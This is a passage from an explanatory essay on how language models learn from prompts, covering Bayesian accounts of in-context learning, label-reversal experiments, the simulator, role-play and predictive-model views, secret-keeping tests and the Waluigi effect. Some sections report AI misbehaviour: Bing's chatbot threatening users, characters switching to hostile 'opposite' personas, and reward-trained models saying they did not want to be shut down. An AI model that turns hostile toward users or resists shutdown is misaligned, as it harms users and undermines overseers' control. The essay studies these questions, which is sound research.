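Here k is the number of tokens in an example. Each KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how much worse the rival predicts one token, on average, than the process that generates the examples. The two ε terms bound the noise from the start of each example and from the separator between examples. Longer examples add terms on the left but none on the right, so they make the correct source easier to identify.

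Under this condition, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible answer for the task. The theorem also assumes that the model matches the training distribution exactly and that the right source was part of the training mixture. Every join between examples must be possible under the right source, and the separator, such as a line break, must not be strong evidence for another source. If a rival is too similar to the right source to meet the condition, it gives similar answers. For that case, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

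These are strong assumptions, and real text doesn't come from a hidden Markov model. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning and describes later work that needs fewer assumptions. One such analysis bounds the error at log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context.

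### The experiment with an artificial language

Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset called GINC. Five hidden sources generated 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. The researchers trained small networks on these documents and tested them on prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

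| Network (vocabulary of 50 tokens, 64 examples of 10 tokens) | Average penalty on new text | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs are an older type that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the larger transformers but did much better on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. The result also shows that two networks can predict training-style text about equally well and still respond differently to prompts. The theorem rules this out by assuming a perfect fit. Xie and colleagues also stress the gain from 12 to 16 layers, but the 95% intervals for those two accuracies overlap.

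In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from a single source, and when they contained every possible token transition but in random order. Variety was therefore not enough, and each document also had to stay with one of several sources. In-context learning also failed for prompts from five sources outside the training mixture.

Two further results resemble the behaviour of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In one version of the dataset, the first few examples lowered accuracy below its level with no examples, but further examples restored it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural prompt format initially interferes with the network's predictions. Reynolds and McDonell had seen a similar dip when they added a single example to their translation prompt.

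### Examples with wrong labels

Suppose a prompt shows 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative" by the toss of a coin. An ordinary machine-learning program trained on them would learn nothing about sentiment. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested prompts with random labels on 26 datasets and six language models, though they ran the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still did clearly better than with no examples.

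Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. In most set-ups, replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned how to do the tasks, and they linked this to Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location. Unlike Reynolds and McDonell, they considered examples the clearest and easiest way to specify a task.

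Xie and Min explained how this result fits the Bayesian account in a 2022 post for the Stanford AI Lab. The texts, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of texts with labels are all evidence about the hidden source. Random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing, and the rest can still be enough to identify the task.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the prior matters so much here. Suppose a document uses the two labels either in their usual sense or reversed, and 5% of the labels are errors in either case. Each correct label multiplies the odds of the usual sense by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. Eight correct and eight wrong labels cancel out, leaving the prior, which favors the usual sense because "positive" nearly always goes with praise in existing text. If a document could also assign labels at random, this mix of labels would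 make that possibility more likely. But random assignment gives both labels the same probability, so it makes the prediction less confident without changing which label is more likely.

If all eight examples have reversed labels, they multiply the odds of the reversed sense by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. An ideal Bayesian predictor would then expect reversed labels even if only one document in a billion used the labels this way.

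Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. On classification, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points, while MetaICL, a model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92% of the benefit it got from correct examples. Several of these tasks had only two labels, so making every label wrong reversed them, which makes MetaICL's result hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating on the examples.

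The averages also hid large differences between tasks. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different set-up on 17 datasets. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on average for each percentage-point drop in correct labels. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Labels mattered least on tasks where the models did little better than guessing, so some of the apparent robustness may be because the models gained little from the examples.

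### Reversed labels in larger models

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models of several sizes prompts with 16 examples per label and the labels reversed. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversal should score well below 50% on a two-label task. Small models' scores changed little. The largest GPT-3 fell to about chance, while OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, mostly giving the reversed answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Large models also did well when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, so that they could learn what each label meant only from the examples.

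These results limit what the 2022 experiment can show. Large models do use the pairing of texts and labels when it is consistent, even when it contradicts the labels' usual meaning. Post-training can weaken this ability. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on instructions, never scored below chance. But this effect isn't universal, since text-davinci-002 was also post-trained and didn't show it.

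Later experiments on small models gave a different result. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight examples with reversed labels to a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights. Its accuracy on film reviews was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correct labels, so it performed near chance instead of reversing its answers. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review, which is evidence for the labels' usual meanings. Krishna Kumar reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for the models, which follows from the definition, because a prediction counts only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, and these always differ.

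By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks that required understanding a passage. Size is not the only factor, and the number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed many more examples to reverse its labels than to adopt a persona. A mathematical model of belief updating predicted the reversals with a correlation of 0.96. A low prior for reversed labels would explain why they take so many examples.

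*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) presents a different challenge to Xie and colleagues. Liu confirmed that random labels do little harm, then gave six base models eight examples that all had the same label. After eight descriptions labelled "cat", the models labelled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% after a balanced set. As Liu acknowledges, this fits a Bayesian account, because eight identical answers are strong evidence that the answer is always the same. One model still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none right when all eight were.

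In Liu's main test, the labels were a mix of five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave these five words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and return to the ordinary meaning. Whether it should depends on which sources the learner considers. If they include documents with made-up labels, such as codes or puzzles, eight nonsense answers are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too. The result still counts against a version of the theory in which every hidden source is a familiar task with its usual labels.

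GPT-3 could also learn tasks that probably weren't in its training text. Xie and Min mention an experiment in which it learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. They suggest that a source could combine several hidden parts, such as a topic and a rule for swapping labels, so a new task could be a new combination of familiar parts. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any task can be described this way.

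### Why typical prompts narrow the range of tasks

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used the same mixture formula to study what prompts can and can't do. In *meta-learning*, a training program repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts a network to predict that sequence. The network with the lowest possible average penalty is a Bayesian predictor for that mixture of tasks. Genewein and colleagues argue that language models get similar training from text with many sources, and so should approach this ideal as they improve. Whether large models do so has to be tested separately.

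For an ideal predictor, a prompt reduces uncertainty about the task *on average*. In terms of entropy, H(task | prompt) ≤ H(task), where the left side averages over all prompts, weighted by how often they occur. A particular prompt can still increase the uncertainty, but only if the predictor assigns it a low probability.

Genewein and colleagues give an example with two coins, one fair and one that always lands tails. Suppose the predictor initially assigns the all-tails coin a probability of 1%. After seven tails in a row, that probability is about 56%, and the predictor's uncertainty, measured as an equivalent number of equally likely coins, has risen from 1.06 to nearly 2. The initial probability of such a run is less than 2%. After 14 tails, the all-tails coin has a probability of more than 99%, and the equivalent number of coins is close to 1 again.

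Narrowing the range of tasks doesn't always narrow the range of outputs. A prompt can make it nearly certain that the text is a table of random digits and still leave ten equally likely options for the next digit.

### What no prompt can reach

For an ideal predictor, a long enough prompt can always single out one task from the training mixture. Genewein and colleagues describe two kinds of target for which prompting may fail. One is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the mixture. A source with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, whatever the prompt. The failure on new sources in the GINC experiment is consistent with this, but for a large language model it is hard to say what counts as new.

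The other is a mixture of separate tasks, even if each was in the training data. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The target was a predictor for only two possible coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. After six heads in ten flips, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the 20% coin, so the target predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.76 on the next flip. The original predictor allows for every value from 0 to 1 and gives only 7/12, or about 0.58.

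No sequence of flips placed before the test can correct this, because the posterior would need two peaks to match the target. With an even prior over all coins, the posterior always has a single peak, which gets sharper as flips are added. An equal number of heads and tails puts the peak at 50%, which matches neither coin. Extra heads move it toward the 80% coin and away from the other.

The experiments agreed with the theory. Besides ordinary prompts of six flips, Genewein and colleagues tried *soft prompts*, which are strings of numbers that an optimizer adjusts and that need not correspond to any token. A soft prompt made the networks predict a single 20% coin optimally, which no ordinary six-flip prompt did. But soft prompts failed on the two-coin target, even with 25 positions. Training all the weights succeeded, as did training a small set of weights added to the transformer. However,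 training weights changes the network permanently and can make it worse at its original task.

The two-coin limit depends on the prior. If the original mixture contains only two coins, a balanced prompt leaves both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also show that a *universal* predictor, whose mixture includes every computable source, can be prompted to approximate any computable target, though the prompt may need to be extremely long.

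Reversed labels offer a possible parallel in language models. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) gave instruction-tuned models extra training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the models had to learn from the examples what each label meant. The models could then follow reversed labels on some datasets, although the extra training had included none. Before that training, they couldn't do this on any dataset. Changing the weights achieved what the tested prompts did not, though an untested prompt might have worked.

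## 2022–2023: simulators, role players and predictors

The mixture formula averages over hidden sources without defining them. A source could be a topic, an author, a character in a scene, or the state of the world at the time of writing. Four publications between September 2022 and May 2023 gave different accounts of what a source is. They differ on what a network must infer to continue a prompt, and each makes predictions that the others don't.

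### The model as a rule

In September 2022 Janus, the developer of the Loom interface, posted the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Most of them pictured such an AI as an *agent*, a system that acts to achieve a goal. GPT-3 fit this picture badly because it could write a character who schemes for power and then a rival who ruins the scheme, and it showed no preference for either.

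Like Reynolds and McDonell in their many-worlds analogy, Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which governs how any situation develops, whether or not there are people in it. Janus called the model the *simulator*, and the characters and things in the text *simulacra*. Janus thought that people are mistaken when they judge GPT-3 by one wrong answer, because a different prompt might produce a character who gets it right. Similarly, the same laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam and another who passes, and nobody attributes the first student's ignorance to physics.

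On this view, a test score measures the model together with one prompt, and there is no neutral prompt that shows what the model "really" knows. This fits Janus's own finding that GPT-3 sorted numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program.

Based on the physics picture, Janus also expected that GPT-3 wouldn't try to make text more predictable or resist being switched off, though an agent that wanted to predict text well would have reasons to do both. In pre-training, a model predicts text that already exists, so its outputs have no effects that the training could reward. This argument covers only training by prediction, since reward training scores text that the model generates. Janus added that a model trained by prediction can produce characters with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better model doesn't always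 write cleverer characters, because predicting a foolish character well means writing foolish lines.

### The model as a reader of authors

Janus made few claims about the inside of the network. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes infers part of what a document's author believes and wants, and that this inference then affects what the model writes. Researchers could check this claim, because if it is true, they should be able to read an author's traits from the network's activations and change the text by changing those activations.

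Andreas first tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, including the statements that contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fit an A author, 33% fit a B author, and 36% fit only an author who believes both sets. About two thirds of the articles were therefore internally consistent, although the network's output as a whole was not.

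A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. For comparison, suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one statement. After five statements from A, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author believes only A. One in 16 authors who believe both sets will draw all five statements from the same set, and even an ideal reader will misjudge them, so that reader would be right 97.9% of the time. On these assumptions, the network's state contained nearly all the information about author type that five statements provide. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A articles, 89% of the samples were A-type.

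Andreas also collected results from networks trained on real text. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. It separated positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing it at a high value made the network write favorable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write unfavorable ones. In another experiment, researchers edited a network's representation of a full beaker to match that of an empty one, and the network then never wrote an instruction to pour out that beaker.

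Goals are harder to locate, and the evidence about them comes from prompts. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions.

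Even with Professor Smith, 42% of the answers were untruthful. Andreas also quotes an example in which a version of GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by adding that she always made it when the narrator was a child. No author with consistent beliefs would write both. Andreas cautions that each of these experiments found one narrow trait, not a full representation of an author's mind.

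### The model as a predictor of what a camera records

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable language model has to model an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. To predict a news report, for example, it needs information about the events as well as the reporter's habits. They expected a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly, since detail about distant events improves next-token prediction less.

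They explain their view with a thought experiment about a system that learns to predict what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond from the vault and puts a screen in front of the lens, the pictures can look the same as if the diamond were still there. A perfect predictor would then predict pictures of a diamond in both cases, so its output wouldn't reveal whether the diamond had been stolen.

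A language model's "camera" is the process that turns the world into training data. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing ends up on the internet, and programs collect it, filter it and split it into tokens. The model can learn about the world only from what this process records.

When such a model receives a prompt, it first infers which states of the world would probably have led to this text, then predicts what else the camera would record in those states. It can infer earlier conditions from later events. If a text reports that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is very likely in the ground today.

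Hubinger and colleagues were interested in this because it might make a model do useful work. In their example, the prompt records that a researcher has started a project, and the model has to produce a record from one year later. The prompt doesn't describe the year in between, so to predict the later record well, the model has to infer what the researcher probably tried and what came of it.

However, a user can't simply tell the model that the project succeeded, because a prompt conditions on somebody having written a text, and people also write things that are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 such projects succeed, and that 90% of the successful ones and 5% of the failed ones are reported as successes. That makes 18 true reports and 49 false ones. If the prompt contains a report of success, the probability that the project succeeded is therefore 18/67, or about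 27%. A model that predicts accurately will usually continue with the kind of paper that follows a false claim.

| What the prediction is conditioned on (invented numbers) | Projects that remain | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2% |
| A report of success exists | 67 | 27% |
| The project succeeded | 20 | 100% |

Hubinger and colleagues call the middle case an *observation conditional*, and it is the only kind of conditional a prompt can supply. Typing "New York Times" above an article doesn't show that it came from the Times, because anyone can type those words. Even if the training data included web addresses, an address would be another observation that somebody could have faked or mislabelled.

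On this picture, greater knowledge can lead a model to a stranger conclusion from the same words. Suppose a text reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Hubinger and colleagues support their picture mainly with an argument about what good prediction requires. They list several alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They also count some kinds of further training as conditioning, an idea that a later account, the persona selection model, applies to a chatbot's character.

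### Does a predictor have to simulate?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objected to calling these models simulators, because predicting a text can take much more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers followed by the primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633, and nobody knows a practical way to factor very long numbers of this kind on an ordinary computer. Similarly, the model has to predict the results reported in a scientific paper, while the scientists only had to write down what happened.

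Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. Anyone can make an error without trying, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who reproduces someone's errors isn't necessarily as error-prone as the person she plays. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it thought the way people do.

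In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader agreed that the training task is prediction but pointed out that this doesn't settle what the trained network is. Another criticism was that a task has no particular difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. People see well enough, for example, without perfectly predicting the signals from their own retinas. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of the claim, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

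Janus could accept the narrower claim, since Janus also held that a model can be more capable than the characters it writes. The claim does count against a common misuse of the simulator picture, the assumption that a model can never do better than people because it learned from human text.

A later review on LessWrong went further and called the core thesis of *Simulators* wrong. The reviewer takes simulating a system to mean developing it forward in time, step by step. A network given a hard geography question probably just tries to answer it, without simulating the person who wrote the page. Even role-play involves a lot of thinking that isn't simulation. An actor in a historical film studies the period and worries about which scenes will be hard, which the character doesn't do.

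Defenders of the essay replied that it uses "simulation" to mean the sampling process, not anything inside the network. On their account, the text is the state of the simulated world, each new token moves that state forward one step, and the network is the rule for taking the step. This doesn't require the network to contain a copy of the Earth or of anyone's mind. A comment under *GPTs are predictors not imitators* similarly suggested that people use "GPT" for two things, only one of which should be called a simulator.

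The reviewer replied that almost any program that runs in steps would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. This resembled the chess engine objection to the multiverse label. A defender pointed out that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, will look for the strongest move rather than continue in Carlsen's style. But a system trained to predict varied text should continue differently depending on whose text it receives.

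Another participant suggested predicting a base model's output by working out which real process most likely produced the text so far and what that process would produce next. The reviewer thought that this merely restates the training task, and that no human source knows as much as a large model. The participant replied that base models do have difficulty combining kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has together, for example to write a rap about blood donation that also weighs the evidence properly.

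The distinction between sampling and the network is a good answer to the objection that *Simulators* gets the network wrong, but it also makes the essay's claim weaker than many readers took it to be. The distinction leaves open what the network represents while it computes a token, which needs to be studied separately, with experiments like the ones Andreas collected.

### The model as an improviser

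Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, wanted a way to use words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without meaning them literally. A chatbot's hidden opening text describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would. The conversation then adds to the description and can override it. The paper took no position on what the network represents.

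Shanahan and colleagues use the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly threatened users and declared its love for one of them in February 2023. The rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself are both familiar characters in the training text, so a conversation that resembles such a story can lead the model to play one of them. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this behavior is role-play "all the way down" and doesn't reveal the model's true self. They add that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can still do real harm while playing a part.

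A language model is more like an improviser who hasn't decided who the character is than an actor, who usually studies a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues say that the chatbot maintains a *superposition* of characters. They use this physics term to mean a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. Each new line makes some of them less likely.

This leads to a test of why a model has said something false, in which a user regenerates the same answer many times. If the model is making things up, the answers should vary widely. If its training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it should keep naming France as the champion, as an honest and well-informed person would have in 2018. If it is playing a dishonest car dealer, its answers might also be stable within one conversation, but they should change with what the buyer knows. The dealer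 would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to one who knows only the age.

Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind. The test is less reliable for chat models because post-training can concentrate a model's outputs on a few answers, so a chat model might invent the same falsehood every time.

### Twenty questions with no object

The best-known illustration in the paper is a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it and then asks yes-or-no questions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot does not settle on an object at the start, as a person would. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot generates the name of one that fits its answers.

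The evidence for this is that when the user regenerates the last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the same answers, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In that version, the players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each may answer freely as long as some word still fits all the answers.

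Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy fix in a footnote. The model could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user, or put it in the conversation in code. Once the choice is in the text, later answers can depend on it. Many newer chatbots write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the case needed testing again.

### Do reasoning models keep a secret?

A disagreement about facts can look like a switch to a different secret thing. If a model answers that its secret thing isn't an object and later reveals that it was a dog, it may not count dogs as objects. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving the model a list of words and a table of which attributes apply to each, and telling it to answer from the table.

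*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses numbers instead. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to n, the model confirms that it has one, and the user asks whether it is, for example, 7. The researchers tested 17 models, asking about each number in a separate copy of the conversation. If a model really holds one number, its probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1 across all the copies, even if it picks some numbers more often than others. For ten numbers, a 2% chance of "yes" to each gives a total of 0.2, and a 30% chance gives 3. A total of 1 wouldn't prove that the model holds a number, though, because a model that holds none would also reach it with a 10% chance of "yes" to each.

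In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason before they answer. In Hangman, one player chooses a secret word and the other guesses it letter by letter. Suppose the visible pattern is "_a_e", and "cake" and "lane" both still fit. If the user guesses "k", the right reply depends on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the public conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

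Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can keep a secret and stay consistent with it. This is slightly too strong, because a model that always chose "cake" after the same opening could work out the word again at every turn without memory. Their proof does rule out keeping a secret that could have been different after the same opening.

In the experiment, a simple program played four turns against each model, and the conversation was then copied. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words tested all fit the game so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. A model passed if it had not given the secret away, said "yes" to the word it had revealed, and said "no" to the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions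 about symptoms. Each score in the table comes from 50 games.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

A model that answered "yes" to exactly one of the five candidates, chosen at random, would pass 20% of the time, and most scores without the reasoning are below that. Some models denied every candidate, including the one they had just revealed, and others confirmed several. Qwen3 32B did badly as a patient even with its reasoning because it tended to reveal the illness.

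Standard chat interfaces also delete the reasoning between turns, according to Baldelli and colleagues, who found the same failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short private note can replace the full reasoning. The four models scored between 76% and 100% on Hangman when a fixed routine had them rewrite such a note, typically under 100 tokens long, at every turn. Memory systems that only looked up earlier parts of the conversation didn't help.

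These results support what Shanahan and colleagues said about the original game. They also show that the weakness has little to do with intelligence, because the same model passes or fails depending on whether its choice remains in the text it conditions on.

Within a single reply, however, models do settle some words and answers before writing them. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which a model chose a rhyme word before writing the line leading up to it, and other work in which researchers could read a model's answer from its internal activity before the reasoning began. But in the usual sampling loop, only the drawing of tokens is random, so if a model silently chose a secret word, the same preceding text would lead to the same word every time. The Hangman scores suggest that models rarely use such a choice to keep their answers consistent.

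### The Waluigi effect

If a chatbot is a distribution over characters, some of the characters that seem good may only be pretending to be. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, argued that prompting or training a chatbot to be good makes it easier to get the opposite behavior from it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the mischievous rival of the hero Luigi.

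In Nardo's example, a prompt contains a dialogue in which Bob says that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats only a full English breakfast. Bob may really hate croissants, but the dialogue also reads like the start of a novel about a country that bans them, in which Bob secretly loves them and will join a rebellion. Nardo gives three reasons why the opposite character should be easy to elicit. People tend to state rules where someone is likely to break them. Specifying a character's traits takes a lot of text, but reversing them takes very little more. And stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

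*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* objects that this shouldn't hold for simple traits already common in the training text. A model trained on a lot of both polite and rude writing doesn't need further training in politeness to learn what rudeness is.

Nardo also claimed that the change goes only one way. A rebel Bob who secretly loves croissants can praise English breakfasts for as long as necessary, so each line of that praise fits both versions of Bob. But a single line praising croissants fits only the rebel, and leaves the loyal Bob with almost no probability. Nardo concluded that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely it is that the chatbot has turned into its opposite.

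How likely depends on the rate of switching. If the chance of a switch is s on every turn and no switch is ever reversed, the probability of at least one switch in n turns is:

P(switched by turn n) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.001, this is about 10% after 100 turns and 63% after 1,000. With s = 0.00001, it is 1% after 1,000 turns. These results also depend heavily on the formula's assumptions that the rate stays constant and that the character never switches back.

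| Assumption (invented rates) | 100 turns | 1,000 turns | 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 chance of switching per turn, never back | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same, with a 0.01 chance per turn of switching back | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% chance that the character was a pretender from the start, who slips with a chance of 0.001 per turn | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |

The last row describes an ideal Bayesian predictor that conditions on the whole conversation. Each loyal line is slight evidence that Bob is sincere, so the chance of a switch on the next turn keeps falling. The total chance of a switch can't exceed 5%, the initial probability that Bob was a pretender, however long the conversation lasts.

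A commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* made this point with an example. Luigi always writes "A", while Waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and at first the two are equally likely. Every "A" doubles the odds of Luigi. The chance of a "B" is 25% on the first turn, about 17% on the second if the first was an "A", and 10% on the third if the first two were both "A". The probability that a "B" ever appears is only 50%.

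Another commenter replied that real models can read only a limited amount of text. If the model in this example sees only the last ten letters, ten "A"s in a row leave Waluigi with a probability of 1/1,025, and further "A"s can't lower it. The chance of a "B" then stays at about 1 in 2,000 per turn, so one will appear eventually. If Waluigi never goes back to "A" after that, the change is permanent. The limit restores the constant rate that Nardo's argument depends on, but if it were 100 letters, that rate would be only about 1 in 10³⁰.

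Nardo's evidence from real conversations comes from a collection of the Bing chatbot's bad behaviour. In it, the chatbot often switched from polite to hostile, and Nardo saw no case of it switching back. But people share conversations because they are strange, so the collection doesn't show how many ordinary turns passed without a switch. A conversation in which the chatbot became rude and then recovered would also have been a less interesting example. One commenter had never seen a switch and suspected that the examples were cherry-picked.

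Nardo also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues in which reward training made models more likely to say they didn't want to be shut down. These results are evidence that training can strengthen an unwanted trait, but they don't measure how often a character changes during a conversation. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to follow many long conversations from the first turn and count the switches in both directions. In the comments, Nardo conceded that a switch to the opposite character isn't inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

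## 2022–2026: how chat training reshapes the distribution

Janus, Andreas and Shanahan wrote mainly about base models, but most people now use post-trained models. When someone asks a chat model for a poem, it usually writes one. This seems to support the view that prompts are commands, so anyone who holds the conditioning view has to explain why commands began to work.

### Why orders began to work

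Post-training changes which continuations a model is likely to produce after a request. In existing text, a request can be followed by many things, but in instruction-tuning examples it is nearly always followed by a good response. Preference training then favours the responses that raters like. After enough of this training, a poem is by far the most likely continuation of "Write a poem about trees", so the model appears to follow instructions even though it still only produces one token after another.

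The special markers around a chat message also help. They rarely occur in ordinary web pages, so they are nearly conclusive evidence that the text is a conversation with an assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a bare request a 10% chance of coming from a text in which somebody fulfils it. If the markers are 10,000 times as common in such texts as in others, adding them raises that chance to 99.9%.

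A defender of the conditioning view can reply that an order in the prompt is strong evidence that the text is one in which people obey orders. As it stands, this reply is almost impossible to refute, because it can also explain a refusal as the continuation of a text in which somebody refuses. To test the reply, we have to say in advance what texts in which people obey orders contain, and how often.

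### What would count against this reply

Suppose a user pastes in a letter that ends with "Answer in German" and asks for a summary. Most texts of this kind continue with a summary in the user's language. A model that always switched to German would be evidence against the conditioning view, because it would be responding to the form of an order and ignoring the surrounding text.

Conflicting instructions could provide another test. A system prompt might require answers in English while the user asks for French. If the model treats both as evidence, the probability of a French answer should rise gradually as the user repeats the request or gives reasons for it. If the system prompt has fixed authority, the repetition and reasons should make no difference. Krishna Kumar's experiment tested a milder conflict, between an instruction to classify sentiment and examples with reversed labels, and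 the model scored close to chance. That looks more like two pieces of evidence cancelling out than like the instruction overriding the examples, though a model answering at random would score the same.

An instruction not to do something is a harder case for the conditioning view, since mentioning something in ordinary text often makes it more likely to come up again. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", the most common answer became 37, at 52%. The instruction affected the answers, but they were still far from random. Pure conditioning would have removed 42 and scaled up all the other numbers by the same factor, so to reach 52%, 37 would have needed about 11% of the original answers, or half of those that weren't 42.

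Jang and colleagues also gave the model instructions that specified a whole distribution of answers. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. They also told it to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It never gave the three forbidden answers, but it never gave 5 either.

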